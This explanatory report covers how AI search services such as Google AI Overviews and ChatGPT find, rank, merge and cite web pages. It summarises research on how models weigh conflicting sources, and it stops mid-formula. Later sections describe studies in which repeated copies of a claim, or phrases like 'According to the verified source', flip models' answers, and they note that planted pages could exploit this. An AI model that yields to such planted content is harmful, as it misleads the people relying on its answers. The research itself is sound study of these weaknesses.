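# How AI search answers choose their sources and show where claims come from

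## What an AI search answer is and how it is put together

An AI search answer is a reply that a language model writes from web pages retrieved for the query, usually with links to some of those pages. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write fluently on almost any subject. Google shows these answers, called AI Overviews, on its regular results page. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot give similar answers in a chat.

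Before AI search, a search engine mostly returned a ranked list of links. The ranking strongly influenced what people read, since few look far down the list, but readers still picked a page and decided whether to trust it. Each site's name appeared next to its link, and if two sites disagreed, both could be on the screen. With a written answer, the software has already picked the pages and weighted them before the reader sees anything. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), a comparison of AI and ordinary Google results across 243 countries, describes this as a shift from navigation to synthesis, in which people read a single answer "delivered in one voice" instead of choosing among sources.

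### From the question to the answer

When someone types "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" into Google, Google first decides whether to show an AI answer. For many searches it shows only links, and the rule it uses to decide has a large effect on who sees AI answers.

If the system decides to search, it may send the question as typed, or split it into several related searches, such as one on storing rice and another on food poisoning from reheated rice, and combine the results. Splitting a question this way is called query fan-out. Google's guide *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes it as a feature of AI Mode, the separate conversational version. The wording of the question also affects the search. Google warns in the same guide that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses.

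The search returns far more pages than the answer can use, so the system ranks them next. For the rice question, the pages might include a government food safety page, a recipe blog and a forum thread, and only those near the top move on to the next step. Google says it has built its core web ranking systems into AI Overviews for this purpose.

In the step loosely called reading, the software places text from the selected pages in the model's input, next to the question, and the model composes its reply from that input. What the model learned in training can also affect the reply. Suppose a British health page advises eating the rice within a day and an American one allows four. The model may give one figure, give both, or blend them into something like "one to four days", which neither page recommends. Google has tried to influence this step in AI Mode by training the model with rewards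 for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the inputs support.

Some systems have the model insert links to sources as it writes, while others add them afterwards by matching the finished sentences to passages. Either way, software adds the links, and a linked page may not contain what the sentence claims.

Last, the system displays the answer. Google puts an AI Overview above the other search results, and a long one is partly hidden until the reader clicks "Show more". For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 AI Overviews in spring 2026 and found that each had at least one link, with a median of eight. Some links include a fragment of the source's text in their address, which shows the passage Google meant to cite.

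The steps run in order, and an early failure is hard to repair later. If the search misses the food safety page, the answer can't draw on it, however carefully the model writes. The model can also misstate a page that the search did find, and better searching would not prevent that error.

This report often uses four terms for parts of this process. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the general method in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. It lets the model answer questions about events after its training and gives readers sources to check. Grounding means basing an answer on retrieved documents, or checking it against them, instead of relying only on what the model learned in training. Source weighting covers everything that makes one source count for more than another, including its search ranking and how the model handles conflicting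 pages. Provenance display is the set of links, labels, previews and quotations that show readers where a claim came from.

AI Overviews are a form of RAG, or close to it. Google says they run on a customized version of its Gemini model, which works with its ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Google argues that because AI Overviews are designed to show only what good web results support, they "generally don't 'hallucinate'" (produce fluent statements with no basis) as other language models might.

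### Reliable, supported, true

That argument conflates three separate questions: whether the source is reliable, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. People often treat a good answer to one as an answer to the others.

In the rice example, an answer might link to a careless recipe site that says cooked rice keeps for two weeks, and repeat that figure. The source supports the claim, but the source is poor and the claim is false. Or the answer might link to the food safety agency and add a tip about freezing that isn't on the agency's page. The source is reliable and the tip may even be correct, but the tip is still an unsupported claim because the linked page doesn't back it up.

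Xu and colleagues measured the first two properties, reliability and support, separately. They measured reliability with an existing 0-to-1 score for websites, derived from several sets of expert and crowd ratings, on which reuters.com gets 1.000 and facebook.com 0.407. To measure support, they used a language model to split the answers into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The two properties were largely independent, so an answer that cites more reliable sources does not necessarily represent them more accurately.

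Comparing an AI Overview with the pages it cites can reveal claims that those pages contradict or don't support. In one of their examples, an Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another Overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival. No cited page mentioned AXS, though the claim could well be right.

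Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. In the study's climate category, which consists largely of searches for weather forecasts, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. Xu and colleagues do not treat this as a real failure rate, because Google takes temperatures and wind speeds for such searches from a structured weather feed, and the cited weather sites update constantly. By the time the researchers' software fetched those pages, often hours or days later, the numbers had changed. Many of the claims may have been accurate when they appeared, though a reader who clicked through the next day could not have confirmed them.

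### How the products developed

Google placed answers above its links for years before language models could write them. Featured snippets, which date from 2014, are boxes at the top of the results that quote an automatically selected passage from one web page. They link to that page, so readers have only one source to check.

Search services began giving the public answers written by a model in late 2022 and early 2023. In December 2022, the start-up Perplexity launched a search service that replied in prose with numbered citations. Microsoft added Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, to its search engine in February 2023. Google ran a version as an opt-in test from May 2023 and launched it in the United States as AI Overviews in May 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search in October 2024.

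Unlike Perplexity and ChatGPT, which people choose to use, AI Overviews appear in ordinary Google searches without being requested. Xu and colleagues point out that many readers may not realize a machine wrote them. In March 2025, Google introduced AI Mode, at first as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers. AI Mode takes follow-up questions and gives written answers to far more queries than AI Overviews do. By the third quarter of 2025, it was available globally in 40 languages and had over 75 million daily users, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

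Google reported more than a billion users of AI Overviews in March 2025. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the figure at over 2.5 billion a month, with more than 1 billion for AI Mode. These are Google's own counts, and for AI Overviews a "user" is presumably little more than someone whose search brought one up. The counts are therefore good evidence of how many people see the answers, but not of how many want them. Google does argue that people who see AI answers search more. In October 2026 Pichai credited AI investments with the fastest growth in search queries for five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but a rise in total searches cannot show by itself what caused it.

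In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience". Measurements from before the summer of 2026, including those below, therefore describe a slightly older results page.

### When an AI Overview appears

Google publishes general criteria for when it shows an AI Overview, but no thresholds. According to its 2025 guide, Overviews should appear where they add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in their quality. Google aims to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. They may also be absent for breaking news, and Google tries to limit them for "data voids", which are uncommon or nonsensical searches with little good material on the web.

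Outsiders can only find out how this works in practice by running many searches. Each day for 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues took the queries trending in the United States, across 19 topics, and entered them into Google using an automated browser with no search history. Of 55,393 queries, 13.7% brought up an AI Overview.

That average varied widely by kind of query. AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, which the researchers identified by a first word such as "how", "who" or "is", and for 9.5% of the rest. The rate was 84.3% for queries beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who", perhaps because a name is easier to look up than an explanation. Even among queries that were not questions, longer ones got an AI Overview more often, with a rate of 38.7% for those of six words or more and 3.4% for those of two words.

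The share was much higher in Aral and colleagues' data, where 67% of queries sent from the United States in 2025 got an AI answer, up from 42% in 2024. Most of the gap between the two results probably comes from the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which tend to be short and topical. Half of their sample was about sports, and fewer than 8% of the queries were questions. Aral and colleagues drew 10,077 of their 11,372 queries from three research collections built around questions, from Google, Microsoft and the website Quora. They labeled two-thirds of the whole set as questions.

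By a rough calculation, phrasing alone could account for around three-fifths of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. Applying the rates that Xu and colleagues measured for questions and for other queries to Aral and colleagues' mix gives an overall figure of about 46%. Subject matter may explain the rest, since trending queries often concern current events, for which Google says it limits AI Overviews, and the research collections mostly do not. The two teams also defined a question differently and searched several months apart. Neither figure is an estimate for all Google searches. AI Overviews rarely appear when someone types in team names but appear most of the time when someone asks Google to explain something.

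The study by Aral and colleagues is stronger on change over time. They ran the same queries in both years, so the rise from 42% to 67% reflects changes Google made, not changes in how people search. Over the same period, the number of countries with AI Overviews grew from 7 to 229. France, Turkey and China were among those still without them.

Repeating the queries also revealed a change that Google had not announced. The share of Covid searches that got an AI answer rose from about 1% in 2024 to about 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link this to the change of US administration and the new administration's reversal of policy on online misinformation. The increase is too large to be noise, even though only 74 of their queries were about Covid. Their explanation is much less certain, because two snapshots most of a year apart don't show when the change happened, and Google may just have grown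 more confident in its health answers.

Google's stated policy on sensitive topics is also hard to see in the 2026 data. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 7.5% of political queries, well below average, but on 26.6% of health queries. Google did not hold back on every big news event either. On April 2, when searches about the Artemis II launch peaked, the overall rate rose to 32.1%, more than twice its usual level.

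## How candidate pages are found and ranked

ChatGPT cites only pages that its own search has returned. Chen and Koudas (2026) confirmed this in *What Drives AI Citations?*, where they asked a small ChatGPT model 651 questions about home internet service, 13 times each. They used OpenAI's programming interface, which lists the pages each search returns, and all 22,315 citations pointed to pages on those lists. Among pages of the same website, how often a page appeared in the search results and how high it ranked explained 32% of the variation in its citations, while 14 features of the page itself, such as its length and wording, explained 2.8%.

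### Getting into the index

A search engine looks for pages in an index, a database built for fast lookup, rather than on the live web. Programs called crawlers visit pages in advance, and the engine stores what they find in the index. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found, in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, that Google crawls trillions of pages, gives each a score and tries to keep worthless ones out of its index. Quality and popularity also affect how often Google revisits a page, so the index may hold an old version of a page that Google rarely revisits.

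For AI Overviews and AI Mode, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet (the short extract under an ordinary search result), and the site's owner must not have opted out. ChatGPT has its own crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and a site that blocks it keeps its text out of ChatGPT's summaries, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*. A blocked page's link and title may still appear in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because OpenAI also gets page addresses from other search providers.

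OpenAI executive Nick Turley testified in the Google case that the company began building its own index after quality problems with outside providers. The company aimed to answer 80% of queries from that index. The remaining 20% are much harder because they depend on obscure pages that a new search engine may not have discovered, so the best page may never be a candidate.

### Splitting the question

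The next step is query fan-out, in which the model runs several related searches for one question. The guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced in May gives the example of someone asking how to fix a weedy lawn. The model might search for weedkillers, chemical-free methods and ways to prevent weeds. Both AI Overviews and AI Mode may use fan-out, according to Google's *AI features and your website*.

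The rewritten queries can contain things the user never typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may add an approximate location or a fact from its saved memories, so that a vegan who asks about nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT kept 43% of the question's words, added the current year to 23% of its queries and added a brand the user hadn't named to 28%. When the model recommended a brand for a question with search switched off, it added that brand to its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise, so its training affects which pages it finds.

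The number of searches depends heavily on the model. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this using data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, averaged 1.45 queries per answer, while GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.82, spread over about three rounds. The share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's queries that used the operator restricting a search to one site rose from 25% to 55% in later rounds. For questions asked in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English about 70% of the time, which presumably excluded many Chinese pages. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the exact figures are already out of date.

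Fan-out also makes the list of candidates unstable. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, its two sets of search queries overlapped by 2.7% and the two sets of cited pages by 15%.

### Matching words and matching meaning

For each query, the software must quickly narrow billions of pages to a manageable number. The older method is to compare words. A widely used formula called BM25 gives a page points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words, less for each repetition, and an adjustment for the page's length. Google's traditional ranking worked in this style, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of interview notes from the antitrust case. Word matching works well for names and error codes, but less well when the page and the question use different words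 for the same thing, such as "refrigerator" and "fridge".

The newer way compares meanings. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q stands for the query's numbers and d for the page's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Each length, ‖q‖ or ‖d‖, is the square root of the sum of that list's squared numbers. A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, a query (3, 4) and a page (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same query and a page (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the software can compute the pages' embeddings in advance, which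 makes the search fast.

Google's system of this type is RankEmbed. It ranks pages by q · d, the numerator of the cosine formula. This gives the same order as the cosine if all the lists have the same length. Nayak described RankEmbed as extremely fast and good on common queries, but sometimes poor on rare ones.

ChatGPT's searches also seem to rely more on meaning than on matching words, even though its queries look like strings of keywords. In Chen and Koudas's data, a page's rank had a correlation of 0.20 with its similarity in meaning to the query and 0.08 with its BM25 score, a measure of keyword matching. Both correlations are low, so most of the ordering must come from signals that the researchers couldn't observe.

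### Authority from links

A page claiming that cooked rice keeps for two weeks can match the question as well as a page with the right figure. Search engines therefore also score pages on qualities that don't depend on the query. The classic example is PageRank, which Google's founders introduced in 1998. It measures a page's authority by the links pointing to it, and a link from an important page counts for more:

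PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

In this formula, p is the page being scored, and the sum covers every page q that links to it. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the total number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85 (unrelated to the d in the cosine formula). A page with a score of 0.010 that links to ten others passes 0.85 × 0.010/10 = 0.00085 to each. If it linked to only two, each would get 0.00425. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

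Google still uses PageRank, though apparently in a changed form. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim described it as relating to distance from a known good source, and as one input to a broader quality score. Kim called that score hugely important and said it was largely static and depended mostly on the site rather than the query. A new thread on a well-regarded forum may therefore benefit from the forum's standing before anyone who knows the subject has read it. Another Google signal, Navboost, records which results people clicked for a given query over the past 13 months.

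Links seem to matter more for Gemini than for ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that a page with one standard deviation more sites linking to it got 33.7% more citations from Gemini and 3.7% more from ChatGPT. But they counted the links after the citations, so some of the links may be a result of the page's visibility.

### Merging the lists

After fan-out, the software has several ranked lists and needs one. It can't simply add up the scores, because a BM25 score of 14 and a cosine of 0.8 are on different scales. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

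RRF(p) = Σ 1/(60 + rank of p)

The sum covers every list in which page p appears. Suppose a question about cooked rice produces two searches, one about storage and one about food poisoning. A forum thread ranks second for storage and third for food poisoning. The food safety agency's page ranks first for food poisoning, but its title and text say little about storage, so it doesn't appear in the storage list.

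| Page | Storage search | Food poisoning search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | 2nd: 1/62 | 3rd: 1/63 | 0.032 |
| Official page | not listed | 1st: 1/61 | 0.016 |

Although it never came first, the forum thread wins by almost two to one, largely because the constant 60 makes the difference in score between neighboring ranks tiny. A page ranked 61st in both lists would still narrowly beat a page ranked first in only one. With a constant of zero, the official page would win by 1 to 0.83. The method favors pages that are fairly relevant to several versions of a question, which is sensible when the versions are good. It also puts a specialized page at a disadvantage, even one that answers part of the question better than any other page.

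Reciprocal rank fusion is a standard method for merging ranked search results. Neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed that it uses this formula for AI answers. OpenAI's interface returns a single merged list for about four queries at a time without showing how the software merged the results. Chen and Koudas found that a page returned by several of these search calls had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. Almost any merging method, including rank fusion, would produce that pattern, because a page that suits the question well will keep turning up.

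Jiang and colleagues used the formula, with the constant 60, to predict ChatGPT's citations from rankings that outsiders can see, namely Google's results and those of OpenAI's programming interface. When they compared one cited page with one uncited page from those rankings, the formula ranked the cited page higher about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Pages that rank high in several lists are therefore more likely to be cited, whatever formula ChatGPT uses.

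### Reranking and the final cut

Embedding search is fast because it computes each page's numbers before anyone asks a question. A reranker is a second, more thorough model that processes the question and the page's text together. It can detect, for instance, that a page about keeping rice is about uncooked rice in a cupboard. Reranking takes much longer per page, so services apply it only to the top results of the first search. In the example above, a good reranker might move the official page back to first place.

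Google has used language models of this general kind in its ordinary ranking for years. However, it grounds its Gemini models with a faster system called FastSearch, which relies on RankEmbed signals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search and produces lower-quality results. Google uses FastSearch for the Gemini app and Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. The court made no finding on whether AI Overviews also use it.

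The last step is to cut the list down to what the model will read, often a few passages from each page. This can leave out a warning further down the page. If the agency gives its storage limit in one paragraph and a stricter limit for takeaway rice in another, the model may receive only the first paragraph.

In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6th to 10th and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of that drop comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. The researchers gave the model behind ChatGPT the same sources in different orders. It cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

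The amount of text retrieved from a page may also affect whether the page is cited. In the extracts Jiang and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.5 Instant, 16.9% of those cited had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those not cited. A longer extract gives the model more material to use in its answer, but the difference could also reflect the kinds of sites that supply longer extracts.

### What the companies disclose

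Google publishes a lot about ranking in general. It says its AI features depend on its core ranking systems and that pages need no special files or markup to appear in them. On "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could do real harm, Google says it is stricter about showing information from reliable sources. It also publishes more than 180 pages of guidelines for the people who rate its search results, which treat trust as central to a page's quality. Google (2026) listed all this for the UK's competition regulator in February and objected to the "broad and onerous disclosure obligations" the regulator was proposing.

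None of this material gives the weights of the signals, the method for merging fan-out results or the number of passages that reach the model. The higher bar for sensitive topics has no published threshold either. Google has a commercial reason for the secrecy. Kim argued that rivals could easily copy the quality score if they saw enough data, and said that even leaked Google documents naming parts of the ranking system did not include the curves and thresholds. The court ordered Google to share some index data with competitors, but not its quality and popularity signals.

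Outside data supports some of Google's advice. A growing industry sells publishers ways to earn AI citations, such as adding blocks of frequently asked questions. Chen and Koudas found that pages with these blocks had 18.1% more citations when they compared pages across different websites, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website. Sites that were already popular used the blocks more, which made the blocks look effective.

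The claim about core ranking is harder to reconcile with their results. They ran a small Gemini model connected to Google Search, then entered the model's own queries into Google. Of the pages Gemini cited, 93% did not appear in Google's top 50 results for any of those queries. FastSearch's shorter, rougher ranking might explain the difference. The result may not apply to AI Overviews, which run on a different version of Gemini and may retrieve pages differently.

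OpenAI says ChatGPT ranks results "using multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information", but it doesn't list the factors. It also says it can't guarantee any site a place. Microsoft gave a more concrete account in court, where it said Copilot writes a query, sends it to Microsoft's search engine Bing and reads the results. Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, which also determines the order of its citations. Chatbots like Copilot treat search results as fact, so a Bing ranking error can carry over directly into the answer.

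Google may soon have to explain more about how it ranks pages, at least in the UK. Publishers complained to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Google might rank their pages unfairly and gave too little notice of changes. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results, including those in AI features, by objective criteria and to be transparent about how it does so. Google has until December 17 to comply, according to the CMA's summary of the rules, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA declined to define "objective" further, so it isn't clear how much detail publishers will get.

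### Forum threads and the Reddit deals

Forum threads suit conversational questions partly because their titles are often phrased the same way. Someone who asks "is rice from Sunday still ok to eat" may find a Reddit thread with nearly the same title, while the official page is called something like "Storing and reheating food". That similarity gives the thread an advantage in an embedding search. The thread may also contain dozens of replies, each worded differently and making a slightly different point, so one of them is likely to match one of the fan-out queries.

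The evidence on page wording fits this explanation. On sites that didn't belong to the internet providers in the study, Chen and Koudas found that pages got 23.6% more citations when their titles matched the questions one standard deviation better, and 25.7% more when their best-matching paragraphs did. They didn't analyze the text of Reddit threads because Reddit disallows automated access, so applying the result to Reddit is an inference.

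A page that matches the query well may still not be cited. ChatGPT consulted Reddit threads often but cited them rarely. At the same rank, their odds of being cited were 0.30 times those of other pages. By contrast, Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations in the same study. A thread that ChatGPT didn't cite could still influence its answer, because the model may have been given the thread's text.

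Google earlier limited its AI answers' use of user-generated content "that could offer misleading advice", 9to5Google reported. In May 2026, the answers began to include previews of online discussions and social media posts. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, explained the change by saying that people increasingly look for advice from others.

Google and OpenAI pay for access to Reddit under deals announced in February and May 2024. They can use Reddit's data interface, which delivers posts and comments in a structured format as people post them. Reddit blocks many other crawlers, so a licensed company can have complete, current threads in its index while a competitor may have old copies or none. Threads missing from an index can't become candidates.

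The deals don't show that either company ranks Reddit higher in return. Neither has announced such a term, and a data feed need not affect ordinary ranking. Kim said that Google keeps feeds from companies such as Twitter in indexes separate from the one behind its regular results. ChatGPT's low rate of citing Reddit is the opposite of what paid promotion would produce, although that test used OpenAI's programming interface, which may not carry the licensed material. If Reddit did become more visible after 2024, the cause could be longer, more conversational queries or Google's stated interest in firsthand advice. The new British rules forbid Google to consider whether a publisher has a commercial agreement with it when ranking unpaid results. The Competition and Markets Authority wrote that rule in response to publishers' general distrust of Google's ranking, and did not conclude in its decision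 that Google had favored Reddit.

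## How the model weighs pages that disagree

The selected passages reach the model as one long text. In the standard design, no step counts how many pages support each answer, and no page has a fixed weight. The model writes its reply roughly a word at a time, and everything in the input affects how likely each next word is. If one page gives one day as the limit for storing cooked rice and another gives four, "one" and "four" each get a probability, and the wording, order and number of the passages can all change those probabilities.

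The finished answer doesn't show how much each page influenced it, so researchers measure this by changing one feature of the input, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Relevance to the question

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on how models weigh conflicting web pages. They collected pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and counted how often its answer agreed with each. In four of the five models, all but GPT-4, answers agreed more often with paragraphs closer in meaning to the question.

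The researchers also edited the paragraphs. Adding an opening line to say the text was about the question made the model substantially more likely to give the answer that the paragraph supported. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or made this slightly less likely.

Those models are long out of date, and they couldn't use web addresses or publication dates, which the researchers had removed. If the result holds for newer models, a page that closely matches the question has an advantage both in the search and when the model writes the answer.

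### Position in the input

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models recalled information from the beginning and end of a long input much better than from the middle. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes this U-shaped pattern, known as "lost in the middle", as the most prominent finding on the effect of position. But according to research reviewed in *Lost at the End* (2026), the direction and strength of the effect differ between model families.

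The order of conflicting pages can have a small effect on a model's answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models one passage that agreed with their initial answer and one that opposed it. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the agreeing passage came first. Position had a larger effect on citations in Chen and Koudas's test of ChatGPT's model, described above.

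In realistic searches, the order in which a model receives passages may hardly affect its average accuracy. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that good search systems also rank misleading passages highly, with at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for more than 60% of queries. A favorable position therefore helps bad passages as well as good ones, and arranging passages to suit the model worked no better than shuffling them. The order could still decide the answer to a single question when two pages are evenly matched.

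### The name of the source

To isolate the effect of the source, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations, which the models could not have learned in training. Each pair appeared as two tables that differed in one detail, such as a birth date, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers recorded the probability of each choice without sources, then how it changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position.

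Researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Overall, government agencies had the most influence, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Real outlet names affect choices too. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose among three articles on the same news event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, for *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* Swapping the outlet labels noticeably changed which articles most of the larger models picked. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. In a separate test with research papers, models chose the *New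 England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% for computer vision papers.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that models barely considered a news site's reliability when deciding how far to accept its figures. In the study, 13 models, including GPT-5, answered questions with numerical answers and were then told that a real news site had given a particular figure. The size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship. Newer and larger models did no better on reliability. The models had some relevant knowledge, as their own ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with an established reliability score, but they made little use of it unless prompted.

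The two results are compatible. Schuster and colleagues compared very different kinds of source and used invented facts, so the models had little besides the source to judge by. In the other experiment, every source was a news site, and the models usually had an answer of their own. Together, the results suggest that models favor institutions over individuals but barely distinguish good news sites from bad ones. The distinction between news sites may matter more in practice, because news searches often return mostly news sites.

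### Repetition

Repeating a claim can reverse a model's preference for institutional sources. Schuster and colleagues showed models a government table once and a conflicting table from a social media user twice. All 13 models favored the user's version, although the repeat added no new information or source. On average, the repetition shifted the probabilities by 30 percentage points.

Two variations show that repeating the text had far more effect than the number of people behind it. When identical tables came from two different users, the shift was 34 points. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

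Repeating one page's claim can sway a model even when each copy is reworded. Naphade gave models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer, either taken from different pages or paraphrased from a single page. Across four models, the paraphrases reversed 70% to 77% of answers, compared with 63% to 68% for different pages. With only one or two passages, different pages reversed more answers in Llama-3.1-70B, the model Naphade examined most closely. Repetition had less effect when the input already contained a passage on each side, so including a dissenting page may give some protection against it.

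A test with news reports suggests that stronger models can discount copies, but only if something identifies them as copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
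|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Identical copies made the two small models much more likely to accept a claim, although they accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The increases for the Gemini models were too small to rule out chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when a note identified the copies, but it still accepted 36% when the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story.

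Copies are common on the web. Metales and colleagues found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited pages traced back to the same original source. All 256 answers had passed Tencent's test for correctness, so citing several pages that share a source doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong, but the extra links can make its support look broader than it is.

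Not every test finds that duplicates do harm. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a study in which duplicating a retrieved passage word for word left overall accuracy unchanged, though some answers could still have improved while others got worse. Duplicates are most dangerous when the repeated claim is false, which gives people who plant pages a reason to publish the same claim in several places.

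### Wording

A confident phrase can make a claim more persuasive even when nothing backs it up. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was a wrong answer. The note reversed 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. The researchers also varied the phrasing for the five open-weight models. A hedged suggestion reversed the fewest answers, and the "verified" version reversed the most.

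No one had verified anything, and any web page can contain the same phrase. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in arithmetic. Nine models adopted a user's figure more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is". Both experiments put the claim directly into the prompt, so they don't show how often such phrases on real pages change search answers.

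### What the model learned in training

Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted facts the models had already learned. After three copies, phi4 accepted 24% of these claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16%, compared with 90% and 76% for the claims about invented people. The models accepted claims that the experiment treated as genuine updates to known facts at similarly low rates, 20% and 11%. A model may therefore keep giving an old answer when a retrieved page correctly reports that something has changed.

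Newer models seem better at keeping a correct answer when a source contradicts it. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92% of the time when a news site contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when models changed a wrong answer, they moved further from the truth slightly more often than closer to it. They also used outside information best on the question sets where their initial answers were most accurate. This means models are least able to recognize a bad page where they know the least, which is where search is supposed to help.

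### Three ways to answer

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of systems that answer from company documents, includes a simple conflict. A memo schedules an event for October 28 at 10 a.m., while a notice on a website moves it to October 29 at 3 p.m. A model could respond in three ways:

- **Silent choice:** "The event is on October 28 at 10 a.m."
- **Blending:** "The event is on October 28 at 3 p.m."
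- **Open disagreement:** "The memo gives October 28 at 10 a.m., but a website notice moves the event to October 29 at 3 p.m."

A blended answer, which takes the date from one document and the time from another, is wrong whichever document is right. It can arise because the model composes a sentence piece by piece and nothing forces all the pieces to come from the same passage. After "October 28 at", the model can continue with either document's time and still produce a fluent sentence. The usual safeguard is the model's learned tendency to keep related details together, which doesn't always hold. Links can make the error harder to spot because each linked document contains part of the answer.

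This can also happen with facts about different items. *Phantom Merge* (2026) defines a group of errors in which a model chooses one item and then describes it with unsupported details, including some that belong to another item. For example, a travel assistant might recommend one hotel and credit it with another hotel's free breakfast.

With numbers, blending can produce a value between the sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures where a model's estimate falls between one source and the others:

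SPI = (ŷ − c)/(a − c)

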